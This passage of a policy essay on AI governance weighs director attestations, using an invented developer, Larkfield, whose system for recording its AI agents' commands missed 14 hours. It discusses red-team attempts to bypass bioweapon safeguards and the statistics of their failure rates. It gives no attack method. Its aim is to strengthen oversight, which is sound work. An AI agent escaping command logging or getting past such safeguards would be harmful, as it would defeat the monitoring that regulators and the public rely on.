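### Two statements for an AI developer to sign

The value of an attestation for AI would depend heavily on its wording. Larkfield, the invented developer whose recording system stopped in heavy traffic, might ask a director to sign this statement of fact:

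> From 1 January to 30 June, Larkfield recorded every command that its AI agents ran on company computers, except during the 14 hours listed in the annex. Internal audit confirmed this by comparing the records with separate network logs.

To sign it honestly, she would need a complete list of the computers that agents can use, because the statement is false if an agent worked on an unlisted machine. She would also need evidence from outside the recording system, because that system can't show the commands it missed. If the network logs contain 4,000,000 commands and the records contain 3,988,000, someone has to account for the other 12,000 and show that they all fall within the listed 14 hours. She should also find out who compared the logs with the records and whether that person reports to the manager who runs the recording system.

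A director or officer doesn't need to be an engineer to ask for any of this. An auditor could repeat the comparison and should get the same answer.

A statement about the adequacy of safeguards is much harder to sign:

> After the enquiries described in the annex, I believe that Larkfield's safeguards were in use throughout this period and adequately limit the risk that its released models will help someone make a biological weapon.

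Here the director first needs to know what "adequately" means. If the law doesn't define the word, Larkfield should state how much risk it considers acceptable and why. She then needs to know which attacks the company tested, how skilled the testers were, and whether the safeguards cover every way of reaching the model, including through business partners. She should also hear from the employee who is most worried about the safeguards, without that employee's manager present.

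Even an excellent test would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose outside experts make 300 independent attempts to get past the safeguards and all of them fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 500 such attempts would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether the safeguards are adequate then depends on how many attempts Larkfield allows before closing an account and how easily the attacker can open another.

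The director could honestly sign the second statement as a declaration of belief if the annex set out the standard, the test results and the main reasons she might be wrong. Without them, readers would learn only that she was willing to sign. A law should therefore require the annex and offer an alternative like New York's, in which she could write, "We have not tested access through two of our partners, and will finish doing so by 30 September." That admission would be more useful to a regulator than a confident but unsupported statement.

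Different people should sign the two statements. The executive who runs the recording system should attest to the facts, because that person knows the most about the system. The chief executive should attest to adequacy, because that person can delay a launch or pay for more safeguards. The outside directors should confirm that they have examined the evidence. If every director signs everything, each may assume that another has checked.

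### Routine signatures

Critics of attestation argue that people stop thinking about a form they sign every year. Healthplex's four improper certifications and ANZ's inaccurate attestations in New Zealand support this argument.

Regulators can make this less likely by requiring evidence and checking some of it. If officials asked a random tenth of companies each year for the documents behind one signed statement, no signer could assume that those documents would go unexamined. Regulators could also tie signatures to risk by having a developer's chief executive sign before each major release and after each serious incident, when there is something new to ask about, instead of every quarter. These measures would make careless signing riskier, but they would not help a conscientious director who doesn't know what to ask.

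### Frightening away good directors

Personal liability may discourage capable people from serving, especially in a field where even careful experts make mistakes. The British evaluation offers some support for this, since it found that less diverse recruitment was an unintended consequence. A firm that must vouch for its managers may prefer candidates with conventional careers. AI developers might likewise appoint cautious lawyers instead of scientists who could recognise a bad test.

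Legislators can protect directors who make honest mistakes after careful inquiry, but the same protection could also cover directors who make no inquiry. The good-faith exemption in California's SB 53 has this weakness. A better rule would limit the defence to signers who could produce the evidence they relied on. A director who had read the test results and questioned the testers would be protected even if the safeguards later failed, which should reassure most good candidates.

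Smith's plan to leave HealthSouth also shows that reluctance to sign can be a valuable warning. If three qualified people decline to sign a developer's statement on safeguards, the regulator should ask why.

### Small penalties and large disasters

No fine or prison sentence for an individual is comparable to the harm from a catastrophe. Even a company may be unable to pay for the damage, so a director's savings would make no difference to the victims.

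Defenders of attestation can reply that signers are penalized for a false statement, usually long before any disaster, and that the penalty only needs to outweigh what they gain by lying. As with Gujarat's auditors, frequent checks can make a fine that the signer can afford effective. If an executive could earn a $5 million bonus by signing a false statement, and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter her. If the chance were one in two, it would only have to exceed $10 million. Prison or a ban from the industry may deter people whom a fine would not.

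This reply is convincing about deliberate lies, but it does not cover an executive who sincerely misjudges the danger, or one who truthfully reports a high risk and launches anyway. Britain's duty to take reasonable steps covers more, because it can penalise careless management as well as false statements. But applying that duty to a dangerous launch would in effect bring back a limit on risk, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would.
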